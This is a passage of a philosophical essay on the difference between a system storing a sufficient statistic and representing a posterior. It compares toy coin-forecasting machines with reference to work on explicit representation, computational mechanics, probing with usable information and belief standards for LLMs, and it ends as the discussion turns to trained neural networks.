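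After a minute with the heater on, someone who started with the first belief would expect 20 or 21 degrees. A reading of 21 would rule out 20. The heater then switches off, and the belief assigned to "off" includes both 20 and 21. Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to lose information in this way, provided they never exclude a possibility that the evidence leaves open.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state. We can interpret it as always believing that the door is in a position where the doorstop will hold it. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial because the belief never changes, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose state changes in complicated ways as clues rule out suspects. They say much remains to be worked out about the cases in between. They also insist that the observer chooses which system to treat as an agent, what its goal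 is and how it achieves that goal, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) discuss the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine's speed steady by closing a valve as spinning weights swing outwards. They accept that we can describe the governor as performing inference, but say it is better to think of it as *being* a model of its environment, from an observer's point of view, than as *having* one. They propose that we can justify the claim that a system has a model if the claim leads to new, testable predictions. Saying that the counter without its output formula has a model would not meet this standard, since anyone who knows its update rule can already predict every change in d without mentioning coins or posteriors.

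## What separates explicit from implicit encoding of probabilities?

"Explicit" can mean several things, and most of them come in degrees. After two heads, the posterior machine stores 0.845 and the counting machine stores 2, so it seems natural to say that the first encodes the posterior explicitly and the second only implicitly.

In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh describes computation as a process that makes implicit information explicit. The expression ∛125 determines the number 5, but the root still has to be worked out. Descriptions of the posterior also differ in how much work they leave. "0.845" needs none, "49/58" needs a division, and d = 2 needs a power, a sum and a division. With a list of 100 tosses, we would have to count the heads and tails first.

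How much computation it takes to extract information depends on who is extracting it. Someone who has memorised the cubes of small numbers gets from ∛125 to 5 immediately. We can therefore measure how explicitly information is encoded by how much computation a particular system needs to extract it. If we required extraction in a fixed time, hardly any English sentence would count as explicit, because long sentences take longer to understand than short ones.

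A system that stores a probability may also take longer to produce it than one that calculates it. One machine might need a long time to find 0.845 in an unsorted list of a million numbers, while another with no 0.845 in memory calculates it in a microsecond. What Kirsh calls the *structural* view ties explicitness to the form in which a system holds information, while the *process* view ties it to how the system accesses that information. *Explicitness with psychological ground* proposes a position between the two that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

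### The queen that comes out early

Dennett once heard a chess programmer criticise a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program had no representation that meant anything like "get the queen out early". *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways this could happen.

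The information might lie in the order of the program's steps. Suppose a program for diagnosing faulty circuits checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. While it checks the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, even if it keeps no record of this. Similarly, a chess program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move looks aggressive enough. Aggressive moves are hard to find early in a game, so the program would soon turn to the queen. The branching version of the posterior machine, which has separate instructions for each history, also works this way. Once it reaches the branch for two heads, its place in the program determines the posterior, whether or not any memory cell contains the history.

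Some of the information might also lie outside the system. Directions such as "two lefts, then a right, opposite the blue car" can lead to a house without stating where it is, but only if the streets and the car are in the right places. In the chess case, good opponents might always answer the program's opening tactics in a way that forces the queen out. Similarly, suppose a machine draws a coin from the bag, tosses it and reports the result. Its reports depend on the probabilities in the bag, but the machine encodes none of them.

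Finally, the program might contain the instruction to move the queen early. Cummins denies that even this would be a belief. The system executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. If the program is stored on a disk, the software that runs it reads the instruction, but the chess system does not. The chess system does represent the positions of the pieces, because it builds a description of them and stores it for later use.

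### Three codes for one posterior

If there are only two kinds of coin, a machine can easily store the whole posterior. Laplace's rule of succession is a harder case, because its hypotheses include every bias from 0 to 1. After two heads, the posterior probability that the bias is below θ is θ³.

A finite system can list the probabilities of a few ranges of biases, but not of every range. For the ranges 0–0.2, 0.2–0.4, 0.4–0.6, 0.6–0.8 and 0.8–1, the probabilities are 0.008, 0.056, 0.152, 0.296 and 0.488. This *listed* code is easy to read, but it doesn't specify how much of the last 0.488 belongs to biases above 0.9.

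A *parametric* code stores a few numbers that determine the whole distribution. Here, it could store just the numbers of heads and tails, 2 and 0. The posterior density is proportional to θ² × (1 − θ)⁰, from which we can calculate the probability of any range. But the numbers specify this distribution only when combined with the formula. If we took 2 and 0 to be the mean and variance of a bell curve, they would describe someone who is certain that the coin has a bias of 2, which is impossible. Some neuroscientists have proposed parametric codes for the brain. In one scheme that Rescorla describes, each neuron has a preferred value, and the mean of a bell curve is the average of these values weighted by how often each neuron fires. The variance halves when total firing doubles.

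A *sampling* code uses chance. Suppose a device picks three random numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs the largest. All three are below θ with probability θ³, so the device's outputs have exactly the posterior distribution. It outputs a number above 0.8 with probability 0.488, although it doesn't store 0.488 anywhere. If the third toss lands tails, the device can update by picking four numbers and outputting the second largest.

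In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, Icard proposes that many of our everyday probabilities are chances of this kind. On this view, your probability for an event is roughly how often your mental model of the world would produce it. Icard is partly answering the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who argued that anyone prepared to update on all sorts of evidence would need probabilities for an enormous number of combinations. Suppose a room may or may not contain a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. There are 32 possible rooms, and Icard counts 80 conditional probabilities that one might ask about. With 40 items, there would be over a trillion possible rooms.

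Icard shows that a tiny network can encode all 80 probabilities. It has one node for each item and ten connections between them, with positive strengths for items that tend to occur together and negative strengths for items that don't. The network repeatedly picks a node and switches it on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on which other nodes are on. After it has run long enough, the nodes that are on represent the items in a random room. To find out how likely a chair is in a room with a window and a lamp, we hold those two nodes on and let the others vary. The chair node is then on with probability 0.81. If we hold the stove and sink nodes on instead, the probability is 0.24.

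This network is a small *Boltzmann machine*. *The sampling brain* (Sanborn and Chater, 2017) emphasises that such networks can learn a complex distribution and sample from it under given conditions with "no explicit representation of probability". It contrasts this with Friston's free energy approach, in which neurons encode the parameters of a simpler distribution that approximates the posterior. In sampling theories of the brain, a neuron's voltage might be one sample.

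A sampling code can be exact and still be hard to read. In the example with two heads, the posterior probability of a bias above 0.6 is 0.784. A system that draws two samples and reports the fraction above 0.6 can report only 0, 1/2 or 1, and it will report 1 about 61% of the time. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suggest that people correct for this by using a generic prior when they estimate probabilities from samples. With Laplace's rule, for example, two out of two would become 3/4. According to *Noise in Cognition*, corrections like this could help explain why people sometimes judge "A and B" to be more probable than A.

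Any random process has some distribution of outputs, so it's also easy to mistake one for a sampling code. Francis Galton built a box in which pebbles fall into slots in roughly the proportions of a bell curve, but the box isn't uncertain about anything. Icard accepts that the chances of different outputs must reflect the subject's point of view, respond to evidence and guide action to count as the subject's own probabilities.

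### A prior that exists only in a rule

All three codes encode a posterior in a state that changes as evidence comes in. A system might encode its prior differently. For example, a machine that uses Laplace's rule, (S + 1)/(n + 2), stores only the number of heads, S, and the number of tosses, n. Its uniform prior is encoded in the constants 1 and 2 in the rule.

Laplace's rule forecasts heads with probability (S + 1)/(n + 2), where S is the number of heads in n tosses. If we replace the 1 and 2 with 5 and 10, the rule has a prior that favours biases near 1/2. After two tosses that both land heads, a machine using the new rule forecasts heads with probability 7/12, or about 0.58, while a machine using Laplace's rule forecasts 0.75. Both machines store S = 2 and n = 2, so their states encode different posteriors only because their rules differ.

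The counting machine's prior is even harder to find, because the ratio of its two priors is 1 and the designer left it out of the formula. Someone who took the machine apart could still work out the prior from the whole rule, but no component holds it. By Cummins's reasoning, the machine executes its prior and does not represent it.

We can move Laplace's prior from the rule into the state by starting the counters at one head and two tosses and using the plain fraction S/n as the forecast. The forecasts are the same as before, but after two heads the counters read 3 and 4, and we can't tell from them how much came from the prior and how much from the tosses. The posterior machine also loses its prior, because the first toss overwrites the initial weights of 0.5. A machine can therefore encode a posterior without retaining the prior that led to it.

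The version of the counting machine that estimates r, the ratio of 0.3 coins to 0.7 coins in the bag, stores its prior separately from the count, so it can correct its estimate of r without changing its record of the current coin. An encoding is also more explicit when the system can change one piece of information without changing others.

### Decoding a posterior from plain memory

Researchers often look for probabilities inside a brain or a neural network by fitting a function that recovers them from its internal state. A posterior is *decodable* if some such function can recover it. But the posterior is decodable even from a complete record of the tosses, because that record is a sufficient statistic. A decoder that counts the heads and tails and applies Bayes' theorem can recover 0.845 from the table machine's record of two heads. The observer's side supplies the prior and the likelihoods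 and does all the inference, as it did with the tape recorder that passed the consistency test.

*Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) describes a related step in theoretical neuroscience. Researchers can model how probable each pattern of neural activity is given a stimulus, then use that model to find how probable each stimulus is given a pattern. We can do the same with any measuring instrument. If we know how often each reading occurs in each situation, we can use Bayes' theorem to turn a reading into a posterior, but that posterior could be ours and not the instrument's.

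The usual measure of information doesn't distinguish explicit from implicit encoding. Before any tosses, there is one bit of uncertainty about which kind of coin someone has drawn. Two tosses reduce it by 0.219 bits on average. The record, the count and the posterior machine's weights therefore all carry 0.219 bits about the coin. The *data-processing inequality* guarantees that calculations on the tosses can't increase this amount. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) likewise concludes that a language model's inner representations contain exactly as much information about a property such as a word's part of speech as the original sentence does. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) remarks that this makes it unclear what decoding is supposed to find out.

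### Limiting the decoder

One solution is to restrict what the decoder may do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an army that intercepts encrypted messages. In the usual sense, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But they are useless to an army that can't. Xu and colleagues define the usable information that X provides about Y as

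I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

V is the set of decoders that the observer may use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss a decoder in V can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without seeing X. If V contains every possible decoder, these are the usual Shannon entropies, H(Y | X) and H(Y).

Suppose Y is the kind of coin, and a decoder can read only one of a machine's memory cells. If the table machine keeps each toss in a separate cell, the decoder sees only one toss and gets 0.119 bits about Y. The counting machine stores the sum of the tosses in one cell, so the decoder gets all 0.219 bits. Adding up the tosses has created 0.1 bits of *usable* information, which is possible because the data-processing inequality doesn't apply to this measure.

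This seems to give the right result, but if the table machine instead stored the number of the current row in one cell, the decoder would get all 0.219 bits from it too. We would have to restrict the decoder's arithmetic as well, but one common restriction makes the decoder more accurate on the table machine than on the posterior machine. Under this restriction, the decoder multiplies each stored number by a constant, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability with the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^−total). If the table machine stores heads as 1 and tails as −1, multiplying each toss by 0.847 gives exactly the right posterior, for a record of any fixed length. On the posterior machine, if we set the decoder to convert stored weights of 0.3 and 0.7 correctly, it converts 0.927, the weight after three heads, into 0.859.

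Removing the curve and using the total itself as the probability reverses the result. The decoder reads the posterior machine's weight directly, but no setting works for the record or the count on histories of three tosses. A straight line that gives 0.3 at d = −1 and 0.7 at d = 1 gives 1.1 at d = 3, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative". This suits Xu and colleagues, who want to measure what an observer with limited resources can predict. But it is a drawback for determining which machine represents a posterior, because the amount of usable information can change with the observer's tools while the machine stays the same.

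Two related measures have the same drawback. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* also accounts for how much data the decoder has to learn from, which favours the count over the full record. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible records but only 11 possible counts, so a decoder that learns about each state separately needs far fewer examples if it is given the count. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much usable information a representation adds to a baseline. If the baseline is the record of two tosses, the count adds 0.1 bits for the decoder that reads one cell but nothing for the decoder with the S-shaped curve.

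### Letting the system do the decoding

We could avoid choosing a decoder arbitrarily by basing the choice on what the system itself can read. *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns that a decoder more complex than the system may learn a function that the system could not. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) recommends designing the decoder to measure how much information the model itself could extract. For the coin machines, this means using a copy of each machine's own output stage as the decoder and adjusting the copy's settings.

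The posterior machine would output 0.845 if we changed its multipliers from 0.7 and 0.3 to 1 and 0. The counting machine would output 0.845 if we changed the 0.3 in its formula to 0 and the 0.4 to 1. Unfortunately, the table machine would also output 0.845 if we replaced the forecasts in its list with posteriors. This test rules out a tape recorder that has no output stage, but all three machines pass it.

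*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* acknowledges that its method measures what a model *could* extract, which is an upper limit on what it does extract. If the test is what each machine does extract, the posterior machine passes and the table machine fails, because the table machine goes straight from the history to the forecast. The counting machine's result depends on how it calculates 0.4/1.184 after two heads. If it divides 0.4 by 1.184 directly, it gets 0.338, and the posterior, 0.845, never appears. If it first divides 1 by 1.184, it gets 0.845, which it then multiplies by 0.4. It would be strange if the order of these steps settled whether the machine represents a posterior. A number that appears briefly in a calculation seems to matter only if the machine can use it.

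### One code for many bags

We could instead require the same state to stand for the same posterior in different situations. Suppose an engineer adapts all three machines to two new bags, changing their rules, lists and starting values as needed. After two heads, they store the following:

| Bag | Posterior for the coin that favours heads | Table machine's record | Counting machine's d | Posterior machine's weight |
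|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 coins, equal numbers | 0.845 | heads, heads | 2 | 0.845 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 coins, equal numbers | 0.692 | heads, heads | 2 | 0.692 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 coins, nine to one | 0.980 | heads, heads | 2 | 0.980 |

We can read the posterior machine's weight without knowing which bag is in use, but we have to know the bag to interpret the record or the count. This requirement admits the posterior machine and excludes the other two, however powerful the decoder is, as long as it has no information about the bag. The machine that stores both r and d falls in between, because its two numbers determine the posterior for any mix of 0.7 and 0.3 coins, but not for coins with other biases.

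The counting machine would pass if it added or subtracted 0.847, the natural logarithm of 7/3, instead of 1. After two heads, it would store 1.69, the logarithm of the posterior odds. For the second bag, it would use steps of 0.405 and store 0.81, and for the third, it would start at 2.20 and reach 3.89. The S-shaped curve converts all these numbers into the right posteriors. With the original bag, the new machine's states are the old machine's counts in different units. The two machines differ only in what they would store if the bag were different, just as the rock and the counter differed in what they would have done after another toss.

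However, someone has to decide which situations to include. If each machine could be used only with the original bag, a count of 2 would always mean 0.845, and the requirement would no longer separate the counting machine from the posterior machine. The requirement may also be too strict for brains. Rescorla allows that a brain might use several coding schemes at once, and a brain that used different schemes for different tasks would fail the requirement even if it handled each task perfectly.

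A machine could also pass without using the posterior. Suppose we gave the table machine a printer that calculated the correct posterior for the bag in use and printed it on slips of paper, which we then threw away. The slips would encode the posterior as explicitly as the posterior machine's weights do, but the table machine's forecasts would not depend on them.

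## When does a system reason with a stored statistic?

The printed slips encode a posterior that the table machine never uses. The counting machine uses its count for every forecast, but it isn't clear that the count is a posterior. Any machine that makes these forecasts has to store something about the tosses, so storing a useful number does little to settle whether that number is a posterior.

### What a perfect forecaster has to remember

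Suppose a machine reached the same state after two heads as after a head and then a tail. It would have to make the same forecast in both cases, although the right forecasts are 0.638 and 0.5. Its best compromise would be 0.58, the right forecast after the first head alone, so it would do no better than a machine that ignored the second toss.

A perfect forecaster can therefore forget the difference between two histories only if that difference doesn't change the probabilities of what comes next. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) build a general theory on this point in *Computational Mechanics*. They group all histories that give the same probabilities to every possible future, and call each group a *causal state*. Causal states keep, in their phrase, "every difference (about the past) that makes a difference (to the future)". In the coin example, two histories belong to the same causal state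 exactly when they have the same d.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict as well as complete histories, and that any other states that predict equally well need at least as much memory, measured by the average information in the current state. After two tosses, the full record takes 1.98 bits and d takes 1.56, because d doesn't distinguish heads-tails from tails-heads. They also prove that any states that predict equally well with equally little memory are the causal states under different names, except on histories with zero probability.

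The posterior machine's weight is a renaming of this kind, since it is 0.845 exactly when d is 2. The state of any perfect forecaster must determine d, and d determines the posterior, so the posterior can be decoded from that state. We can't infer from perfect forecasting whether a machine holds a count, a weight or something else, because these are all the same state in the theory.

The theory assumes that the process has been running forever. An observer who had seen infinitely many tosses would already know which coin was in use, so only two causal states would remain. The values of d fit what Shalizi and Crutchfield call *transient* states, which an observer passes through while still learning which coin is in use. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes transient states as reflecting the computation needed to synchronise with the process.

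The result about memory also applies only to systems that predict futures of every length. Suppose a lamp repeats red, red, red, green forever. The next colour is red after both the first red and the second, so a system that had to predict only the next colour, and only once, could treat the two cases alike. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) reports that predicting one step ahead doesn't necessarily imply predicting several. But a system that has to keep forecasting from its own state must distinguish the two cases, because after one more red, the next colour is red in the first case and green in the second. If a machine's state determines its next forecast, and the state and the next observation together determine the next state, then the present state determines every later forecast, given the observations in between.

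### Tracking a hidden process through forecasts alone

When a process has a hidden part, an obvious summary of the past is a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each condition the process might be in. For a coin from the bag, the belief state is the posterior. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) describes how an agent computes its belief state step by step with Bayes' formula.

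Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002), in *Predictive Representations of State*, show that a system can store forecasts of *tests* instead of belief states. Tests are sequences of actions and observations that someone could try. In their example, an object sits on one of five squares in a row. One action, "float", moves it one square left or right at random, though at either end of the row it may stay put. The other action, "reset", sends it to the rightmost square. The system observes a 1 if someone resets the object when it is already on that square, and a 0 otherwise.

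A reset immediately after another reset is certain to produce a 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. No fixed number of recent events is enough to predict this, because the last reset may be arbitrarily far back. A belief state would list probabilities for the five squares, but two forecasts are enough. These are the probability of a 1 from resetting now and the probability of a 1 from resetting after one more float. With each float, the pair changes from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0.5, 0.375), and each pair determines the next.

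Littman and colleagues prove that if a process has finitely many hidden conditions, a list of tests no longer than the number of conditions is enough to predict everything. Every other forecast is then a weighted sum of the forecasts on the list. (In the example this takes five tests, and two suffice only with a more complicated way of updating.) After each observation, the system updates each forecast like this:

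new probability of test = old probability of (observation, then test) / old probability of observation

We can use this rule to build a fourth coin machine, the *forecast machine*, which stores only its current forecast of heads, p. With either kind of coin, the probability of "tails, then heads" is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so after a tail the new forecast is 0.21/(1 − p). "Heads, then tails" has the same probability, so the probability of two heads is p − 0.21, and after a head the new forecast is (p − 0.21)/p. Starting from 0.5, the forecast rises to 0.58 after one head and 0.638 after two, as it should.

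The forecast machine doesn't store a prior, a count or a weight for either coin. Its update still resembles Bayes' theorem, because it divides the joint probability of two future tosses by the probability of one of them. However, the calculation doesn't include a hypothesis about the coin.

Anyone who knows the biases can recover the posterior from the forecast as (p − 0.3)/0.4. This isn't possible in the two-state model of a fair coin described earlier, where each toss changes what an observer should believe about the state that produced it, but the forecast stays at 0.5. Although a belief state determines all the forecasts, it can be recovered from them only if different beliefs predict different observations.

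### Three new questions

So far the machines have only forecast the next toss. Suppose they have seen two heads, and we want them to do something else.

The probability that the next three tosses all land heads is 0.845 × 0.7³ + 0.155 × 0.3³, or about 0.294. Cubing the counting machine's forecast of 0.638 gives only 0.260, because this ignores that each further head would make the 0.7 coin more probable. The posterior machine already has the two weights, so to get 0.294 it needs only a routine that cubes 0.7 and 0.3 before averaging.

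The count also contains enough information to work out the right answer. Someone could feed the counting machine two imaginary heads and multiply its forecasts before, between and after them (0.638, 0.671 and 0.687) to get 0.294, the probability of three heads in a row. They would then set d back to 2. To do this by itself, the machine would need a controller that kept imaginary tosses apart from real ones. The forecast machine could get the same answer from the formula 0.79p − 0.21, which is a weighted sum of the kind that Littman and colleagues' theorem guarantees.

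Next, suppose we learn that the bag holds nine 0.3 coins for every 0.7 coin. The prior odds on the 0.7 coin are now 1 to 9. Two heads multiply those odds by 49/9, so the posterior is 49/130, or about 0.377, and the right forecast is 0.451. The number d = 2 is still a sufficient statistic, since the two heads are the same evidence whatever the bag contains. But the counting machine still forecasts 0.638, because its formula assumes equal priors. Someone has to change the formula, for example by adding the ratio r from an earlier section and setting it to 9.

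The posterior machine can multiply its weights by 0.1 and 0.9 and rescale them, but only because it began with equal weights. Otherwise it would first have to divide out its old prior, which it doesn't store. In this respect the count is better to store, because it contains the evidence from the tosses with no prior mixed in.

Finally, a witness who saw the draw makes a report that is twice as probable if the coin is a 0.7 coin. This doubles the odds, so the posterior rises to 0.916 and the forecast to 0.666. The posterior machine doubles its first weight and rescales. A head multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the report counts as log 2 / log(7/3), or about 0.82, of a head. A whole-number counter can't store 2.82, and if it rounds up to 3, its forecast is 0.671. That error is small, but it grows with more reports. Five independent reports of this kind count as about 4.1 heads, but a counter that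 rounds each one up adds 5.

The version of the counting machine that stores the logarithm of the odds does not have this problem. It adds 0.69 for the witness, or subtracts 2.20 for the new bag. Its stored number looks no more like a probability than d does, but the machine can update it with the same new information that the posterior machine uses to update its weights.

### What the new questions test

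One test is whether a single state can serve many purposes. The posterior machine can use the same two weights to forecast a toss or a run, guess the coin, or price a bet. The counting machine could do all this if its designer worked out a separate formula for each task, but every formula would contain the fraction 1/(1 + (3/7)^d). That fraction is the posterior for the 0.7 coin, so the easiest way to make the counting machine versatile is to have it compute the posterior once and pass the result to each routine.

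The question about the bag tests whether the prior and the likelihood are separate, so that one can change without the other. Experiments on Bayesian transfer look for this separation in people. The forecast machine does surprisingly well, because its update rule depends only on the two biases. If we start it at 0.34, the right first forecast for the new bag, the same rule gives 0.451 after two heads. The counting machine's formula, by contrast, combines the prior, the biases and the final averaging in one expression.

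The witness example tests whether a system can use new kinds of evidence. Hypotheses help here because they let a system compare evidence of different kinds. Once we know how probable a report is for each kind of coin, we can combine it with tosses, or with the coin's weight or colour. The forecast machine has no equally simple way to do this. Its rule covers only tosses, so someone would have to add tests that involve witnesses, or convert the forecast into a posterior and back.

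No machine that discards information is open to everything. If we learn that the bag also contains fair coins, the posterior machine can't work out the probability that the coin is fair, because that depends on the separate counts of heads and tails, which it hasn't kept. The probability can be calculated from the table machine's record, but something else has to do the calculation. If openness were all that mattered, a machine that recorded everything and calculated nothing would be the best reasoner. Decoding from raw records raised the same objection.

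We therefore also need to know whether the machine uses the state, which we can test by changing the state. If we reset the posterior machine's weights to 0.5 each, its forecast falls to 0.5. But resetting d to 0 in the counting machine has the same effect. This kind of test shows that a state affects the output, but not that the state is a posterior.

### Does the count do the work of a representation?

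Philosophers have asked a more general version of this question about inner states. William Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, calls it the "job-description challenge". Anyone who says a state represents something should explain how it functions as a representation inside the system. Ramsey also requires that the state's content be relevant to how the system uses it (quoted in Ward 2026, *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*).

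William Ramsey's main target is the *receptor*, a state that something in the environment reliably triggers. Neuroscientists often say that a neuron represents an edge if it fires when an edge is in view. Ramsey objects that such a state may be only a relay. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but we wouldn't say that its job is to represent them. By this standard, the count in the counting machine looks like a relay between tosses and forecasts.

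William Ramsey does accept two jobs as representational, and Grush (2008) explains both in a review of Ramsey's book *Representation Reconsidered*. In one, a system divides a calculation among several parts, and we can understand what each part does only if we take its inputs and outputs to stand for particular values. The posterior machine's weights plausibly have this job, because one part of the machine updates and rescales them and another part averages with them.

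The other role a stored statistic can play is to be part of a model that the system runs offline to solve a problem. The counting machine doesn't use its count this way as built, but it would if a controller fed it imaginary heads to work out the probability of three heads in a row. The count would then represent the counts that future tosses might produce, which are possible evidence rather than a posterior.

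Not everyone accepts these standards. Ward lists several philosophers who think that William Ramsey dismisses receptors too quickly. Grush agrees that internal models are representations but objects to the suggestion that only classical computer programs have them, since models based on control theory use them too.

The count has a better chance of having content on the account in Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Shea holds that an inner state has content if its relation to something in the world helps explain how the system succeeds at a task. The task can come from natural selection, learning, the organism's survival or deliberate design. One of Shea's examples is a toy vehicle that travels along a line to a charging point. One component's activity correlates with the vehicle's position, another's with the charger's location, and a third's with the distance between them.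 Together these correlations explain how the vehicle reaches the charger.

If light falls on the workbench from one side, the first component also correlates with brightness. But brightness helps explain the vehicle's success only because it correlates with position, so Shea treats the correlation with position as the more direct explanation. Similarly, the count correlates perfectly with the surplus of heads and less well with the kind of coin, but the surplus helps explain good forecasts only because it is evidence about the coin. By analogy, the count may well represent something about the coin itself.

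Even so, it might represent only that this is a 0.7 coin. Shea says that a state carries information about a condition if it makes the condition more or less probable. When d = 2, the probability of the 0.7 coin rises from 0.5 to 0.845, but the 0.845 measures how reliable a sign the count is. Signs don't generally represent their own reliability. If a smoke alarm is right 90% of the time, its ringing still means that there is smoke, not that the probability of smoke is 0.9.

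But the counting machine doesn't treat all positive counts alike. It forecasts 0.638 at d = 2 and 0.671 at d = 3, and it does well because a count of 3 is stronger evidence than a count of 2. If we have to mention the strength of the evidence to explain the machine's success, we have some reason to include it in what the count represents. A closer comparison would be an alarm that rang louder as smoke became more probable, in a building where people responded according to the volume.

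Shea also argues that representations leave a pattern in a system's errors. An error at one stage should cause matching errors at later stages but leave earlier stages unaffected. Suppose the posterior machine has the extra routines described above, and a fault swaps its two weights. Its forecast falls from 0.638 to 0.362, its probability for three heads falls from 0.294 to 0.076, and its best guess switches to the 0.3 coin. Someone who had mixed up the two coins would make all of these mistakes. If the machine had a separate counter for each question, a fault in one counter would affect only one answer. This pattern is better evidence of a shared state than a change in a single forecast, although a single count used by all the routines would also produce it.

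### Four conditions for a belief

Shea sets beliefs aside to concentrate on simpler representations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for belief itself: *accuracy*, *coherence*, *uniformity* and *use*. They wrote these for large language models, where researchers can inspect the inner states directly but have little behavioural evidence. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

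Accuracy requires that what we decode from the state be mostly right where we expect the system to do well. For degrees of belief, this means a good score under a rule such as log loss. The count and the weights score equally well, given the right decoder. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that accuracy alone proves little, because truth coincides with other properties on any set of statements we can check. For example, the true statements may also be the ones most Westerners believe.

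Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to obey the laws of probability and to cover logical combinations. To make its forecast, the posterior machine multiplies 0.845 by 0.7 to get 0.591, the probability that the coin is a 0.7 coin *and* the next toss lands heads. It then adds 0.047, the probability that the coin is a 0.3 coin and the toss lands heads. The counting machine reaches the same total without computing either of those two probabilities.

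Uniformity requires the same decoding to work for different subjects. This resembles the earlier requirement that one code work for many bags, which the posterior machine met and the counting machine didn't. But Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because it makes a representation useful to the people studying the system. They accept that a system could track the truth in a more piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense.

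The use requirement is that the system rely on the state as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this is hard to test when we don't understand the system's overall algorithm. An honest speaker and a liar both benefit from true beliefs but behave very differently. We know the coin machines' algorithms, so we can more easily see that both the count and the weights guide the forecast.

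The posterior machine does better than the counting machine on these conditions overall. However, Herrmann and Levinstein say that their coherence condition doesn't cover how beliefs at one time relate to beliefs at another, and they leave open whether it should. A machine could therefore have beliefs by their standard without doing any inference. If the table machine had a list of posteriors for each bag, it could look up the two weights for the current history and average with them. Its weights would be accurate, coherent, uniform and in use, even though it only looked them up.

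Suppose we let this machine double its first weight after the witness's report, which raises the posterior from 0.845 to 0.916. If the next toss lands heads, the posterior should rise to 0.962. But the machine looks up "heads, heads, heads" and finds 0.927, which leaves out the witness's report. The posterior machine calculates each new posterior from the old one, so it keeps the effect of all the evidence it has received.

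### Is reliable updating enough?

These requirements may seem too demanding for a coin machine. On a simpler view, inference is just reliably updating a sufficient statistic and using it for the system's task.

The simpler view fits how statisticians work. Someone who uses Laplace's rule of succession needs only the numbers of heads and tosses. We wouldn't say that this person stopped doing inference when they learned that the rule let them skip calculating with every possible bias. The mathematics of prediction also gives the view some support. Shalizi and Crutchfield's theory treats the count and the weight as the same state, and Littman and colleagues show that stored forecasts can predict as well as beliefs about hidden conditions.

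A defender can add that the new questions are unfair, because the posterior machine as originally built has no input for witness reports and no routine for runs of three. When we praise it for needing only small additions, we are praising the machine with those additions, which is a different machine.

The simpler view counts too many systems as inferring. We saw that a perfect forecaster can't be in the same state after two histories that call for different forecasts. So any machine that forecasts perfectly from its own state after every history already updates and uses a sufficient statistic. The table machine does this until its list runs out, because a complete record of the tosses is a sufficient statistic and adding each toss to it is a reliable update. On the simpler view, then, saying that a system infers means only that its forecasts match a Bayesian's.

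Requiring the *smallest* sufficient statistic wouldn't help, because a table with one row for each value of d would pass, while a posterior machine that also kept a log of the tosses would fail. Requiring a consistent Bayesian interpretation of the state changes wouldn't help either, because the tape recorder has one.

Even if we accept this and say that inference was never more than matching, the machines would still differ in what happens when the bag changes or a witness speaks, and we would need another word for that difference. The charge of unfairness is also weaker than it looks. Each addition to the posterior machine works with the weights and leaves the existing steps alone, but to adapt the counting machine to the new bag, someone has to redo part of the algebra behind its formula. The machines already differ in this way before anyone extends them, though we notice it only when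 we try.

The more demanding view has its own problem, because it gives no point at which a system starts to reason. The posterior machine can't handle the fair coins, and people fail to use plenty of relevant evidence. Any cutoff for how many new questions a system must handle would be arbitrary. It seems better to say that systems reason with a posterior to different degrees, and to state which changes in the prior, the evidence or the question a particular system can handle.

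The same stored number can then play different roles in different systems. A clerk who has memorised the counting machine's formula and a statistician who derived it both keep a tally of heads minus tails, and on ordinary tosses they do the same work. If a witness turns up, the statistician can double the odds and carry on, because she uses the tally to reason about which coin it is. The clerk has no way to use the report, because he only knows how to put the tally into the formula.

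## What do trained neural networks show?

We know how the coin machines work because someone designed them. A neural network calculates its outputs with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Nobody chooses their values, which training changes in small steps that lower the network's loss on examples. So researchers have to find out whether the result works more like the posterior machine, the counting machine or the table machine.

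### Why training favours the posterior predictive

Suppose we train a network to forecast coin tosses, drawing a new coin from the bag for each sequence and scoring the forecasts with log loss. Of the training sequences that begin with two heads, about 63.8% continue with a third. The network has to make the same forecast for all of them, and its average loss is lowest if that forecast is 0.638, the posterior predictive. The same reasoning applies to every other history, so nobody has to tell the network that there are two kinds of coin. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives the general proof, in which the mix of training tasks acts as the prior. The proof establishes which forecasts are best, but not whether a particular network can produce them or will learn to.

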